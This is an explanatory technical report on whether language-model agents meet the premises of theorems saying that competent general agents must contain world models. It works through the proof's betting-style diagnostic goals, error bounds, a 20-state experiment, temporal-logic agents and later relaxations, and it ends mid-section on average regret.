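# Whether the measured success of language-model agents meets the assumptions of world-model theorems

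## What the world-model theorems require of an agent

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by acting and observing the results. A world model takes the current situation and a candidate action and returns the probability of each possible next situation. Engineers build world models into some agents, which plan by trying out actions on the model. These agents are called "model-based". "Model-free" agents learn directly which action to take and have no component designed to predict consequences. Researchers have long disputed whether model-free agents can become broadly capable. In 1991 the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that they can, because a machine in constant contact with its surroundings can use the world itself as its model.

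An older theorem, which Conant and Ashby published in 1970, proves much less than its slogan that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. It shows that, under strong assumptions, a regulator that minimises the disorder of its environment follows a fixed rule. Even a rule that prescribes the same action in every state would count as a "model" in this sense.

According to *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026), Richens and Everitt showed in 2024 that an agent that performs well under a wide range of interventions on its environment must have learned an approximate causal model of it. *General agents need world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025), which also circulates as *General agents contain world models*, keeps the environment fixed and varies the goals. It proves that if an agent does nearly as well as possible on enough multi-step goals, the rules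 of its environment can be reconstructed from its choices alone, and it gives a procedure for doing so.

The result covers agents of any design, so readers soon applied it to language-model agents, which are language models running inside software that feeds them observations and carries out their actions. These agents now succeed at many tasks. Whether that success counts as the competence the theorem assumes depends on the theorem's definitions of an environment, a goal and a failure.

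### Environments, goals and failure rates

The environment in the theorem is a *controlled Markov process*. It has a finite set of states, a finite set of at least two actions and, for every state s, action a and possible next state s′, a *transition probability* P, which is the chance that taking a in s leads to s′. It has no built-in reward, because the agent's goals come from outside. The agent sees the full state at every step, and the transition probabilities do not change over time. The process is also *communicating*, which means that from any state some sequence of actions can lead to any other.

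The proof relies heavily on this last condition because the agent must return to the same state many times, which is possible only if no action makes that state unreachable. The theorem therefore doesn't cover an environment in which a program can delete the only copy of a file or permanently lose a game, unless a reset counts as a transition. The probabilities must also be constant so that repeated attempts at one transition behave like repeated tosses of one coin.

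An *agent* is a policy, a function that takes the history so far and a goal and returns the next action. The goal plays much the same role as a language model's prompt. The definition doesn't restrict architecture or training. The policy must be deterministic, so that the same history and goal always produce the same action, and it must observe its environment fully. Language models fit both conditions badly because they usually sample their outputs at random and often see only part of their environment. A later proof in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) relaxes both conditions.

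The simplest goal is a set of desired state-action pairs together with a time: now, at the next step, or eventually. A *sequential goal* puts such sub-goals in a fixed order, and its *depth* n is the number of sub-goals. An agent that misses a "next step" sub-goal fails the whole sequence. A single "eventually" sub-goal may take ten thousand steps but still adds only one to the depth. A *composite goal* joins several sequences with "or", so completing any one of them is enough, and its depth is that of its deepest sequence. Richens and colleagues give the example of a maintenance robot that must either repair a machine, through a fixed series of operations, or find an engineer and raise the alarm.

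The *failure rate* δ, also called regret, is one minus the ratio of the agent's chance of achieving a goal to the best possible agent's chance. If the best possible robot would manage the repair-or-alert goal 60% of the time and the actual robot manages it 30% of the time, δ is 0.5. If the best possible robot would manage it only 5% of the time and the actual one does too, δ is zero. A success rate therefore determines δ only when the best achievable rate is known. The theorem assumes a *worst-case regret bound*, meaning a single value of δ that the agent's failure rate does not exceed on any composite goal of depth n or less.

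In the theorems' conclusion, a *world model* means only an estimate of every transition probability, with a bound on the error. It is more than a representation of the current state, such as the board position that interpretability researchers have recovered from game-playing networks, but it falls short of understanding in any ordinary sense.

### Theorem 1 and its proof

Theorem 1 takes an environment and an agent of this kind, with failure rate at most δ on all goals up to depth n, where n is greater than 1. The agent's policy then determines an estimate P̂ of every transition probability P, with

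|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1−P) / ((n−1)(1−δ)) )

The error shrinks as goals get deeper and as the agent gets closer to optimal. Richens and colleagues derive a faster rate of roughly δ/√n + 1/n for a nearly optimal agent on deep goals.

The proof is constructive. It extracts each probability by offering the agent a bet. Fix one transition: action a, taken in state s, with outcome s′. Pick any other action b. Then give the agent this composite goal, which belongs to a family called *diagnostic goals* from here on:

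- either take action a now, then go to s and try the transition m times in all, with s′ coming up at most k times;
- or take action b now, then go to s and try the transition m times in all, with s′ coming up more than k times.

The agent's first action commits it to one branch, since the branches exclude each other. This choice doesn't affect the odds afterwards, because in a communicating environment the agent can always get back to s with probability 1. From then on, the agent only has to keep returning to s and taking a. The number X of the m attempts that end in s′ follows a binomial distribution with m trials and success probability P. The highest achievable probability of success is therefore Pr(X ≤ k) on the "at most k" branch and Pr(X > k) on the "more than k" branch.

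As k rises from 0 to m, the better bet changes from "more than k" to "at most k". An optimal agent switches at the median of the binomial distribution, which lies within one count of mP, so dividing the switch point k* by m gives an estimate of P.

An imperfect agent may switch branches at the wrong count, but δ limits the error. If the agent chooses a branch, that branch must be at least (1−δ) times as likely to succeed as the other, because otherwise the agent's failure rate on that goal would exceed δ. Applying this on both sides of the switch shows that Pr(X ≤ k*) and Pr(X ≥ k*) are both at least (1−δ)/(2−δ). This lower bound is one half when δ = 0, so k* is the median. It falls to one third when δ = 0.5 and one eleventh when δ = 0.9, so k* can lie in the tails of the distribution. Chebyshev's one-sided inequality, which limits how much probability can lie far from the mean, then implies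 that k* is at most √(mP(1−P)/(1−δ)) counts from the mean. Dividing by m bounds the error in the estimate of P.

The number of attempts determines the depth of the goal. The ballot is one sub-goal, and each attempt adds two, one for reaching s and taking a and one for the outcome. A goal with m attempts therefore has depth n = 2m + 1, and substituting m = (n−1)/2 gives the formula in the theorem. The paper's appendix uses n for the number of attempts, while the theorem uses it for depth, so confusing the two gives an error of about a factor of two.

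The extraction procedure uses only the agent's choices, so someone can collect the estimates without the agent carrying out any of the long loops. But the guarantee that the estimates are accurate depends on δ, which describes how completed attempts turn out. Anyone who wants to apply the theorem to a real system therefore needs success rates on the diagnostic goals, or some other reason to believe that those rates are high enough.

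### A worked example

If a transition has probability P = 0.7 and the agent tries it 21 times, the goal has depth 43. The chance of at most 14 successes is 0.449 and the chance of at most 15 is 0.637, so an optimal agent bets on "more than k" successes up to k = 14 and switches to "at most k" at k = 15. This switch point gives an estimate for P of 15/21, or 0.714.

Suppose instead that the agent already switches at k = 12. It has then chosen "at most 12", which has probability 0.148, over "more than 12", which has probability 0.852. Its failure rate on that goal is at least 1 − 0.148/0.852, or 0.827, even if it carries out the rest perfectly. The same calculation gives the following bounds for other switch points.

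| Agent switches at k = | Estimate of P (true value 0.7) | Smallest possible δ |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.571 | 0.83 |
| 13 | 0.619 | 0.62 |
| 14 | 0.667 | 0.18 |
| 15 | 0.714 | 0 |
| 16 | 0.762 | 0.43 |
| 17 | 0.810 | 0.75 |

An agent with δ below 0.18 on these goals can switch at only one point. With δ = 0.5 it can switch at 14, 15 or 16, and the estimate is off by at most 0.06. The theorem's formula allows an error of 0.14 in the same case, because it relies on Chebyshev's inequality, which holds for every distribution and is loose for this one. For the agent that switches at 12, the formula allows an error of 0.24, and the actual error is 0.13. The bound is about twice the error in both cases, so it overstates the competence an agent needs for a given accuracy.

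### What a given accuracy costs

The probability P is hardest to estimate at 0.5, where outcomes vary most. For that value, the table gives the depth n at which Theorem 1 guarantees an error of at most 0.1 or 0.05, and the depth that n must exceed for the guarantee to be non-trivial.

| Failure rate δ | Depth n for error 0.1 | Depth n for error 0.05 | Bound is empty up to depth |
|---|---|---|---|
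| 0 | 51 | 201 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 101 | 401 | 5 |
| 0.9 | 501 | 2,001 | 21 |
| 0.99 | 5,001 | 20,001 | 201 |

The last column is based on the case where P is 0.5. No estimate between 0 and 1 can then be off by more than 0.5, so an error bound of 0.5 gives no information. The formula gives a smaller bound only when (n−1)(1−δ) exceeds 2. For an optimal agent, the first two columns overstate the depth needed. The median lies within one count of mP, so ten attempts, or depth 21, are enough to limit the error to 0.1.

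Richens and colleagues point out that a larger n can compensate for a larger δ. For any δ below 1, the recovered model can be made arbitrarily accurate by making n large enough, so an agent that reaches long-horizon goals even with a high failure rate must have learned a highly accurate model. On the diagnostic goals, one of the two branches always has at least a one-half chance of success, so the best achievable success rate is between 0.5 and 1. An agent with a raw success rate of 10% on all of these goals therefore has a δ of at most 0.9, which is still below 1.

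The trade works only if δ stays constant as n grows, and for real agents it may well not. An agent might cast every ballot correctly but have a 1% chance of abandoning the loop on each attempt. After m attempts, its success is 0.99 to the power m times the optimum, so δ is 0.22 at 25 attempts and 0.92 at 250. At P = 0.5, the guaranteed error bound is lowest near 100 attempts, at about 0.08, and rises with every further increase in depth. With a 5% chance of dropping out, the lowest bound at any depth is about 0.19. The agent's ballots encode the probabilities perfectly throughout, but the guarantee doesn't reflect this because Theorem 1 uses success to infer knowledge, and the agent's success falls for reasons unrelated to knowledge.

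The bound is also weak for rare events, because it limits the absolute error, and for a small P an error that looks small can exceed P itself. With P = 0.01 and 25 attempts, the event never occurs in 78% of runs, so an optimal agent bets on "at most 0" and the estimate is zero. An optimal agent's bets first show that the event can happen at 69 attempts, which requires depth 139. More generally, Richens and colleagues point out that for any finite depth there can be low-probability transitions that the agent does not need to learn. One use they propose for an extracted model is checking the safety of an agent's plans, where rare transitions may be the ones that matter.

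### Transitions without chance

If P is 0 or 1, the product P(1−P) vanishes, and with it the error. Any δ below 1 then gives exact recovery, at any depth that has room for one attempt, which means depth 3. The reason is visible in the bet. When s′ never follows from a in s, "more than 0" is impossible, and an agent that votes for it has no chance of success and a failure rate of 1. Every agent with δ below 1 must therefore vote for "at most 0" at once, and k*/m is 0. When s′ always follows, "at most k" is impossible for every k below m, the agent holds out until k = m, and the estimate is 1. (The pseudocode in the paper subtracts half a count from k*, which suits the general case and misses these two values by 1/(2m).)

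So the success rate required on each goal looks very low. If the best agent would complete every diagnostic goal every time, an agent that completes each one 1% of the time still meets the requirement. But the premise rules out total failure on any goal, because δ is then 1 and the bound is infinite. The proof estimates each transition from its own diagnostic goals, so total failure on one of them leaves only that transition without a useful bound.

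In a deterministic environment, such as most puzzles and much software, a deterministic agent follows one fixed course from a given start, so it either always or never completes a given goal. Its δ on each achievable goal is therefore 0 or 1, and any bound on δ below 1 requires perfection on every achievable goal. Intermediate values arise only when there is chance in the environment, for example in the return to s, or in the agent. But an agent that acts at random breaks the assumption that a single choice reveals its preference.

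### Agents that look one step ahead

The theorem gives no bound at depth 1. Richens and colleagues show in Theorem 2 that this reflects a fact about such agents, not a defect of their proof. The result concerns *myopic* goals, which the agent must achieve immediately after its first action. Even an agent that is optimal on all of these goals need not have learned anything about the size of any transition probability, and no procedure can use its policy to bound any transition probability P more tightly than the trivial range from 0 to 1.

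For each state and set of target states, an optimal myopic agent needs to know only which action is most likely to land in the set. The proof uses an environment where all actions have identical effects. Every action is then equally good for every immediate goal, so any list of best actions is correct, whatever the shared transition probabilities are. An observer who sees only the list can never rule out such an environment. The observer can learn from the agent's choices how actions rank, but not their probabilities. Diagnostic goals reveal the probabilities because they make the agent weigh one count of successes against another.

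### How many goals that makes

The premise of Theorem 1 covers all composite goals up to depth n, an astronomically large set, but the proof uses far fewer. For each transition, meaning each combination of a state, an action and a next state, it needs one goal for each value of k, about m in all. The total is of the order of m × actions × states². For an environment with 20 states and 5 actions and for m = 50, that is 50 × 5 × 400, or 100,000 goals. Richens and colleagues tested the procedure on a small trained agent in an environment of this size. They mention a shortcut, searching for the switch point by repeated halving, which reduces the number to about six goals per transition, or 12,000 in total.

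A hundred thousand goals is a small part of the full set, but each goal is large. Written out as sequences joined by "or", the two branches of a bet with 50 attempts contain 2⁵⁰ orderings of success and failure, about 10¹⁵. An agent that reads English could be given the same bet in two lines. The number of states is a harder problem, because the number of transitions grows with its square. A text adventure with a thousand distinguishable situations and ten actions has ten million transitions, and a computer desktop has more states than anyone could list. Richens and colleagues think other sets of simple tasks would probably also support the conclusion, but leave finding them to future work.

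### From the theorem to language models

Researchers had already proposed that implicit world models explain the "emergent" abilities of large pretrained models, which are skills a model shows without specific training in them. Richens and colleagues discuss this hypothesis, and their theorem suggests a mechanism in which training that lowers regret across a variety of tasks forces the policy to contain a model of the environment. That model can in principle be used for tasks outside the training set. They present this as support for the hypothesis, but they did not measure δ for any language model.

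Richens and colleagues make stronger claims in their shorter statements. The lay summary of *General agents need world models* on the conference's website includes the phrase "no capability without understanding" and compares agents to a human who needs a mental model of the board and the opponent to play chess. Their conference poster includes the line "No model-free path to AGI" but lists the robot controllers PaLM-E, π0 and RT-2 as highly competent model-free agents. Read strictly, "no capability without understanding" contradicts Theorem 2, which describes agents that are perfectly capable at one-step goals and need no world model. The phrase is also hard to reconcile with a paragraph in the paper, where they write that their proof shows a model is encoded in the policy, does not establish whether the agent uses it, and supports no deeper claim about what the agent knows.

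The most enthusiastic reading of the theorem came from outside the DeepMind group, in Suwandi's blog post *No World Model, No General AI* (June 2025). Suwandi connected the theorem with a March 2023 claim by Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, that as a network gets better at predicting the next word, it acquires a more faithful model of the world. In Suwandi's view, the group had now proved this to be a law that governs all general agents. This misreads the premise of Theorem 1, which is about success at goals in one particular environment, up to a stated depth, measured against the best possible agent, and doesn't mention accuracy in predicting text. A language model might satisfy that condition in some environment, and the conclusion would then follow, but the quality of its next-word predictions is no evidence that it does. Suwandi is more careful towards the end of the post, where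 he writes only that the race to scale language models "might be" a race to build better world models.

The LessWrong post *How much information does an optimal policy contain about ...*, which explains research funded by the British agency ARIA, questions the theorem's class of goals. It points out that the theorem needs an agent that succeeds at jumping between each pair of states many times, and it treats maximising a reward as a more conventional goal. The research found that the optimal policy for one reward function gives an observer much less information, equal to log₂ of the number of actions, in bits, for every state. With 20 states and 5 actions, that is about 46 bits of information about 2,000 transition probabilities. An agent can therefore be perfect at one ordinary objective and reveal very little about its environment.

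Language-model benchmarks usually consist of tasks such as fixing a bug or booking a flight, attempted once per environment. They hardly ever require an agent to try one transition fifty times and bet on how often a given outcome will occur. Richens and colleagues could argue that a sufficiently general agent would manage such bets too. Perhaps it would, but ordinary benchmark scores do not test that prediction.

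Sceptics about language models tend to start with evidence that the models lack world models. In *Generative AI's crippling and widespread failure to induce robust models*, Marcus defines a world model as an internal record of people, objects and events that a system keeps up to date as a story or a game unfolds. The record may leave out details, but it has to be trustworthy. He argues that chess and poker should be comparatively easy to model because their rules have long been stable, yet language models are easily led astray even there. If he is right about a given system, the theorem still holds but the system does not meet its premise, because an agent whose choices imply badly wrong transition probabilities cannot have a low failure rate on the deep goals that depend on them.

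A system that fails the premise may still have a good model, because errors in planning or execution raise δ just as ignorance does. Richens and colleagues concede that their method can underestimate what an agent knows for this reason. They also describe a variant that would suit Marcus's question better. If an agent acts consistently with its own model of the environment, whether or not that model is true, the same bets recover the agent's model instead of the true probabilities. If a chess program's model had the knight's move wrong, the bets would recover the wrong move. But the variant assumes that the agent has a model, which is the point in dispute.

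*Agentic Cognitive Depth* (2026) raises the further objection that current language-model agents have only implicit and fragmented world models, spread over prompts, model weights, databases, tools and controller code, and that this makes the models hard to inspect and update. Theorem 1 is compatible with that objection, because an agent in the theorem's sense is whatever turns histories and goals into actions. For a deployed language model, the agent is the network together with its harness, the software that supplies observations, manages memory and executes commands. If this combined system met the theorem's premise, the transition probabilities would be somewhere in it, and many of them might be in a manual that a developer had pasted into the prompt.

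## A trained agent in a 20-state environment

Theorem 1 takes an agent's failure rate as given, but for most real agents nobody knows that rate. Richens and colleagues avoided this problem by generating a small artificial environment. Because they knew every transition probability in it, they could calculate how far an agent fell short of the best possible agent and measure the error in the model recovered from the agent's choices.

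### The environment and the agent

The environment has 20 states and 5 actions. Its transition probabilities are random, except that each action in each state can lead to at most five states. This sparsity makes navigation nontrivial, because in a denser environment almost any policy would eventually reach a given state.

The model-based agent first moves through the environment at random for a fixed number of steps and builds a table of transition probabilities from what it observes. When it receives a goal, it computes the policy that would be best if the table were correct. Richens and colleagues varied the agent's competence only by changing the length of the random walk, from 500 to 10,000 steps. There are 100 combinations of state and action, so the agent tries each about five times on average in the shortest walk and about a hundred times in the longest. For each of eleven lengths,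 they trained ten agents on different random walks. They then ran the extraction procedure, which had no access to the agent's table, on every agent with goal depths from 10 to 600, and recorded δ on each goal.

### A simpler set of bets

In Algorithm 1, the procedure in the proof, the agent bets on how many of m attempts will succeed, in any order. The experiment used a simplified version, Algorithm 2, in which the agent bets on unbroken runs. A "success" means that action a in state s leads to s′, which happens with probability P. The agent first chooses between one success and one failure. If it picks success, it then chooses between m successes in a row and k failures in a row, for k = 1, 2, 3 and so on. The run of failures becomes less likely as k grows, and at some k the agent switches to the run of successes. At that point P^m and (1−P)^k are about equal, and solving for P after subtracting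 1/2 from k gives the estimate. If the agent picks failure at the start, successes and failures swap roles.

If P = 0.7 and m = 10, ten successes in a row have probability 0.028, while one, two and three failures in a row have probabilities 0.3, 0.09 and 0.027. An optimal agent therefore switches at k = 3, and the estimate is 0.72. With m = 100, it switches at k = 30, and the estimate is 0.701.

Each branch is now a single sequence instead of an enormous list of orderings, which makes the goals much easier to write down and plan for, but Richens and colleagues note that the error bounds are weaker. One drawback is that the procedure can't distinguish between small probabilities. With m = 100, an optimal agent prefers a hundred failures to a single success whenever P is below about 0.033, so the procedure gives the same estimate for every probability in that range. By comparison, Algorithm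 1 with 100 attempts can tell a possible transition from an impossible one once P exceeds about 0.007.

The goals are also almost impossible to achieve. At P = 0.7 and m = 100, even the best agent would complete the goal at the switch point only about three times in 10¹⁶ tries. The failure rate δ compares two probabilities of this size, so nobody could measure it by running the agent, though someone who knows the transition probabilities can calculate it. Algorithm 1's goals do not have this problem.

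### Results

Agents trained for longer kept their average regret low on deeper goals. For each agent, Richens and colleagues used regression to estimate the greatest depth at which its mean δ was still 0.04. The mean error of the recovered model fell roughly as one over the square root of that depth, which is also how the error bound in Theorem 1 shrinks.

At every training length and goal depth, the agent had δ = 1 on some goals. This violates the assumption of Theorem 1, so the theorem guarantees nothing about these agents. Richens and colleagues conclude that an observer can still recover the transition probabilities accurately if the agent's average regret on long-horizon goals is fairly low.

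On Algorithm 2's goals, an agent can have a δ close to 1 even if its belief about P is only slightly wrong. Suppose P is 0.7, m is 100 and the agent believes P is 0.75. It switches away from the run of failures at k = 21 instead of k = 30, and so prefers a branch that is about 30,000 times less likely to succeed. Its δ on that goal is 0.99997, whereas the same belief gives a δ of only about 0.8 on Algorithm 1's goals with 100 attempts. An agent can also fail completely because its table sends it round a loop that never reaches s, but its first choices would still reflect what it believes about P.

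Mean regret also depends on the direction of the agent's error, because Algorithm 2 stops as soon as the agent switches. The agent with an estimate of 0.75 answers 22 questions and gets only the last one wrong, so its mean δ is 0.045. An agent with an estimate of 0.65 is equally far from the true value, but it switches at k = 42, gets 12 of 43 questions wrong and has a mean δ of 0.26. The threshold of 0.04 is therefore only a rough guide to how accurate an agent's estimate is.

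### How accurate the recovered models were

At depth 600, the mean error was 0.155 for agents trained on 500 steps and 0.031 for agents trained on 10,000. Richens and colleagues don't compare these figures with a baseline, so the calculations that follow are this report's own.

A trivial baseline that estimates zero probability for every transition has an average error of 0.05, because the probabilities of the 20 next states add up to 1. The models obtained from agents with 3,000 training steps or fewer did worse than this, with errors of 0.058 or more. The models from the best agents reduced the baseline error by less than 40%.

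That comparison is probably wrong, because the reported averages seem to leave out outcomes that cannot happen. The paper describes them as averages over all combinations of state, action and outcome, but two probability distributions over 20 states differ by at most 2 in total, or 0.1 per state, which is less than the reported error of 0.155. The estimates from Algorithm 2 need not add up to exactly 1, but on deep goals they should be close to the agent's own table, whose probabilities do. Over the five or fewer outcomes that can happen, an estimator that always outputs zero has an average error of at least 0.2, so 0.031 is an improvement of more than 80%. A stricter baseline would output 0.2 for each of five possible outcomes. If the environment's generator made all combinations of five probabilities equally likely, this baseline would have an error of about 0.13, which is lower than that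 of the agents trained on 500 steps.

The second reading also explains where the errors come from. Suppose every action has five equally likely outcomes and the random walk visits all 100 combinations of state and action equally often. Someone who only counted outcomes during the walk would then make the errors in the last column below.

| Training steps | Average visits per state and action | Reported error, depth 10 | Reported error, depth 600 | Error from counting alone |
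|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 5 | 0.171 | 0.155 | 0.13 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.137 | 0.104 | 0.10 |
| 2,000 | 20 | 0.111 | 0.072 | 0.070 |
| 5,000 | 50 | 0.082 | 0.044 | 0.045 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 0.066 | 0.031 | 0.032 |

The match is close, considering how crude the assumptions are. It suggests that on deep goals Algorithm 2 recovered the agent's own table almost perfectly, and that the remaining error was sampling error from the agent's random walk. Deeper goals reduced the error only until the bets were fine enough to recover the table. For the agents with 10,000 steps, the error fell from 0.066 at depth 10 to 0.034 at depth 50, and stayed at 0.031 from depth 200 on.

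The agent's construction would lead one to expect this. On the first move, the agent compares P^m with (1−P)^k, using the P in its table, and picks the larger. Its choices are always consistent with its own model, even when that model leads it to fail in the real environment, and this consistency makes the extraction work. The square-root pattern may arise simply because counting errors shrink with the square root of the number of observations. If the depth an agent can handle grows in proportion to its training, the error will also fall with the square root of that depth.

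The experiment is good evidence that an observer can recover a world model from an agent's choices alone, even when the agent fails completely on some goals. It is much weaker evidence that competence requires a world model, because the researchers built one into the agent at the start.

Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, ran a similar test and added a larger environment, a maze with 625 states. Their agents also plan on a table learned from random walks. Lu and colleagues first picked out the transitions on which an agent's bets agreed with the true probabilities. When they put a key and a door at such transitions, the agent reliably fetched the key and unlocked the door. When they put a pen and paper at transitions that had failed the check, the agent often got stuck in loops. This links accuracy at particular transitions to success at a recognisable task. But the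 check needs the true probabilities, and these agents also had a built-in model.

### Agents trained on temporal-logic goals

A more demanding test would use an agent that has no built-in model and has learned by trial and error to follow the kind of goals in the theorem. Those goals are formulas in linear temporal logic, a formal language with operators such as "next" and "eventually". Several groups have trained such agents to carry out formulas that did not appear in training.

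Qiu, Mao and Zhu (2023), in *Instructing Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning Agents with Temporal Logic Objectives*, train an agent to reach individual goals. Their method translates a new formula into an automaton, a diagram of the stages left to complete, and searches it for a good order in which to pursue those goals. Jackermeier and Abate (2024), in *DeepLTL*, instead train a single policy on random sequences of things to reach and things to avoid, and lengthen the sequences as the agent improves. When a new formula can be satisfied in several ways, the agent picks the one its learned value function scores highest. The score estimates the chance of success but favours quicker routes. This choice closely resembles the bet in the theorem's proof.

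Jackermeier and Abate tested both methods on 16 complex tasks, after 15 million training steps in each environment. The figures for Qiu and colleagues' method come from this comparison, not from their own paper.

| Environment | Tasks | Success rate, Qiu and colleagues | Success rate, Jackermeier and Abate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 × 7 grid with letters | 5 | 0.82–1.00 | 0.97–1.00 |
| Robot among coloured zones | 6 | 0.85–0.89 | 0.90–0.98 |
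| Continuous plane with overlapping regions | 5 | 0.00–0.82 | 0.86–1.00 |

These are raw success rates, but δ is at most one minus the success rate, so for Jackermeier and Abate's agent it is no more than 0.14 on any of the 16 tasks. One agent's success also shows what another could achieve. On one task in the continuous plane, Jackermeier and Abate's agent always succeeded and Qiu and colleagues' agent never did, so the second agent's δ was 1.

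These failure rates are low, but the goals are shallow. The randomly generated tasks that involve visiting places in order have three sub-goals, and at depth 3 Theorem 1 gives no information about a transition with P = 0.5, even for a perfect agent. The environments and agents don't fit the theorem's definitions particularly well either. Two of the three environments are continuous, although the theorem requires finitely many states and actions, and the agents sample their actions from a learned distribution. Richens and colleagues write that this line of work "maps precisely" onto their setting, which seems generous. Their suggestion to run the extraction on such agents is still good. These agents have no table from which a model could be read, so recovering an accurate one would be evidence that competence had produced it. *Zero-Shot Instruction Following in RL via Structured LTL Representations*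 (2026) continues the work on agents of this kind.

### From 20 states to language models

The 20-state agents learned in the same environment where they were later tested, and the best ones had tried every action in every state about a hundred times. The same coverage of a text adventure with a thousand situations and ten actions would take a million random moves. A language model that opens an unfamiliar program gets far fewer steps, and most of its information about the program comes from its training text or from instructions in the prompt. The relation between training steps and model error in the experiment is therefore weak evidence of how accurate a language model's picture of the program would be.

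The 20-state agent received each goal as a formula and calculated the odds exactly, whereas a language model would have to understand a bet written in English and estimate the odds before choosing. At P = 0.7, ten successes in a row and three failures in a row have probabilities of 0.028 and 0.027. A model could know P exactly and still get that comparison wrong, and the mistake would appear in Algorithm 2's output as a false belief about the environment. The experimenter could reduce this problem by letting the model use a calculator, or by using only bets where the odds are far apart, though the second option would give a coarser estimate.

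The procedure carries over to language-model agents because it needs only an agent's first choice on each goal. It is also encouraging that extraction can work even when an agent always fails some goals, since any real system will fail some tasks every time. But in the experiment it worked because the agents' choices all came from one consistent table, and a language model's choices may not. An experimenter could check this by continuing to raise k after the first switch, since an agent with a stable estimate of P would switch only once. Algorithm 2 stops at the first switch, so it would return a precise-looking probability even for an agent whose answers went back and forth.

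## Weaker competence assumptions: average regret, random choices and partial models

The agents in the 20-state experiment did not meet the premise of Theorem 1, and language-model agents are further from meeting it. Four papers from 2026 start from weaker premises, and an earlier one derives a world model from success in many environments rather than at many goals. Some of these changes loosen the error bound, and others add an assumption that may be as hard to meet as the old one.

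### Agents that choose at random

Santiago Cifuentes, in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, keeps the same diagnostic goals but lets the agent answer the same bet differently on different occasions. The observer records how often the agent starts with each branch, finds the largest k at which it still chooses "more than k" more often than not, and divides that k by m to estimate P.

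Suppose the better branch of a bet succeeds with probability F and the other with probability 1 − F. An agent that chooses the better branch at most half the time succeeds at most half the time. But an agent with failure rate δ must succeed at least (1−δ)F of the time, so it must choose the better branch more than half the time whenever F is above 1/(2(1−δ)). That threshold is 0.625 for δ = 0.2 and 0.909 for δ = 0.45. At δ = 0.5 it reaches 1, and the constraint disappears. An agent that tosses a coin between the branches and then plays its branch perfectly succeeds half the time on every bet, so its δ never exceeds 0.5 even if it knows nothing about the transition.

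The theorem therefore applies only to agents with δ below 0.5 on every goal up to depth 2m + 1. For them the error is at most

√( 2P(1−P)L / m ) + 2L/(3m) + 1/m, where L = ln( 2(1−δ) / (1−2δ) )

The table compares this bound with Theorem 1 at P = 0.5 and 50 attempts, which is depth 101.

| Failure rate δ | Theorem 1, deterministic agent | Agent that may choose at random |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
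| 0.2 | 0.08 | 0.13 |
| 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.21 |
| 0.49 | 0.10 | 0.27 |

Cifuentes finds the loss reasonable because randomised methods often require less understanding. For example, a fast randomised test for prime numbers uses much simpler mathematics than the best deterministic one.

The ceiling on δ matters more than the looser constants. For the agent that votes correctly but has a 1% chance of dropping out at each attempt, the lowest error bound was about 0.08 under Theorem 1. Under the theorem for random agents, it is about 0.18, reached near 50 attempts. Beyond 68 attempts, the agent's δ exceeds 0.5 and the guarantee no longer applies.

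In a deterministic environment, the agent has to complete every diagnostic goal more than half the time. The better branch always succeeds if the agent plays it properly, so any agent with δ below 0.5 must favour it, and one bet at depth 3 is enough to determine the transition. Theorem 1 requires only a success rate above zero, but it applies only to deterministic agents. A language model that completes each goal in 60% of runs has a δ of 0.4 and meets the newer theorem's requirement, but a 40% success rate is too low.

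An experimenter also needs more queries when the agent chooses randomly. To distinguish an agent that favours a branch 60 to 40 from one that chooses 50 to 50, the experimenter must offer the same bet about a hundred times. For the 100,000 bets of the 20-state environment, that could mean ten million answers, though halving the range of k at each step would reduce the number considerably.

### Environments the agent sees only in part

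Cifuentes then shows that the same bound holds even for an agent that may never know which state it is in, because it receives only an observation that can be identical in several states. The agent needs knowledge only to cast its vote, and can then act at random forever. In a finite communicating environment, it will take action a in state s infinitely often with probability 1, so it completes its m attempts with the same probability as an agent that navigates perfectly.

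The result depends on the goals referring to the true states, not to what the agent sees, so the agent can achieve a goal without noticing. If the goals referred to observations, then in a world where every state looks the same, an optimal agent would need no knowledge of the transitions, and an observer could recover none. The result also depends on the goals having no deadline. Cifuentes expects that a penalty for slowness could make the theorem false. Tests of language models nearly always limit steps, time or money, and random wandering is a poor strategy under such limits. The best achievable success then depends on how well an agent can navigate with what it sees, which the proof does not consider.

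### Goals with two alternatives

A goal in Theorem 1 may join any number of sequences with "or", and the number of such goals grows doubly exponentially with depth. Cifuentes also proves a version that uses only goals with two alternatives, such as "r successes in a row, or s failures in a row". Algorithm 2 uses the same kind of goal, and Richens and colleagues expected it to have weaker error bounds. For a deterministic agent that is optimal on two-alternative goals up to depth 2m + 1, the error shrinks at the rate log m / m, which is faster than 1/√m. The same rate holds for a deterministic agent with δ below 0.5 on such goals up to depth 6m + 1. Leaving constants aside, at m = 1,000 attempts, 1/√m is 0.032 and log m / m is 0.007.

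The faster rate depends on a premise that is harder to satisfy than it looks, because a small error in the agent's belief about P causes large regret on bets about long runs. With P = 0.7 and a run of 100 successes, an agent that bets according to its own belief keeps δ below 0.5 on all these bets only if that belief lies between about 0.693 and 0.703. An agent that meets the premise at this depth already knows the transition probability to within one percentage point, and the theorem does little more than recover that estimate. Using fewer and simpler goals therefore doesn't weaken the requirement.

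### Average regret

All the results so far require the agent to stay within a limit on every goal, but benchmarks report averages. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, proves a theorem about the mean failure rate δ̄ over the diagnostic goals, weighting every combination of state, action, next state and count k equally. The theorem allows the agent to choose at random and to fail some goals every time.

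The theorem uses the *margin* of a bet, the distance between the better branch's chance of success and one half. In a bet with margin 0.25, the branches succeed 75% and 25% of the time. An agent that always picks the wrong one has a failure rate of 1 − 0.25/0.75, or two thirds. If its failure rate on such a bet is δ, it therefore picks the wrong branch at most 1.5δ of the time. For a general margin γ the agent's chance of picking wrongly is at most δ/c, with c = 4γ/(1+2γ). Bets with smaller margins are close to coin flips, and regret says little about how the agent chooses there. The proof concedes these bets entirely, and Chebyshev's inequality limits how many there can be. The average error of the recovered model is then at most

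t/√m + δ̄/c + terms of order 1/m, where t = √( (1+2γ) / (1−2γ) )

and whoever applies the theorem may pick any γ between 0 and one half.

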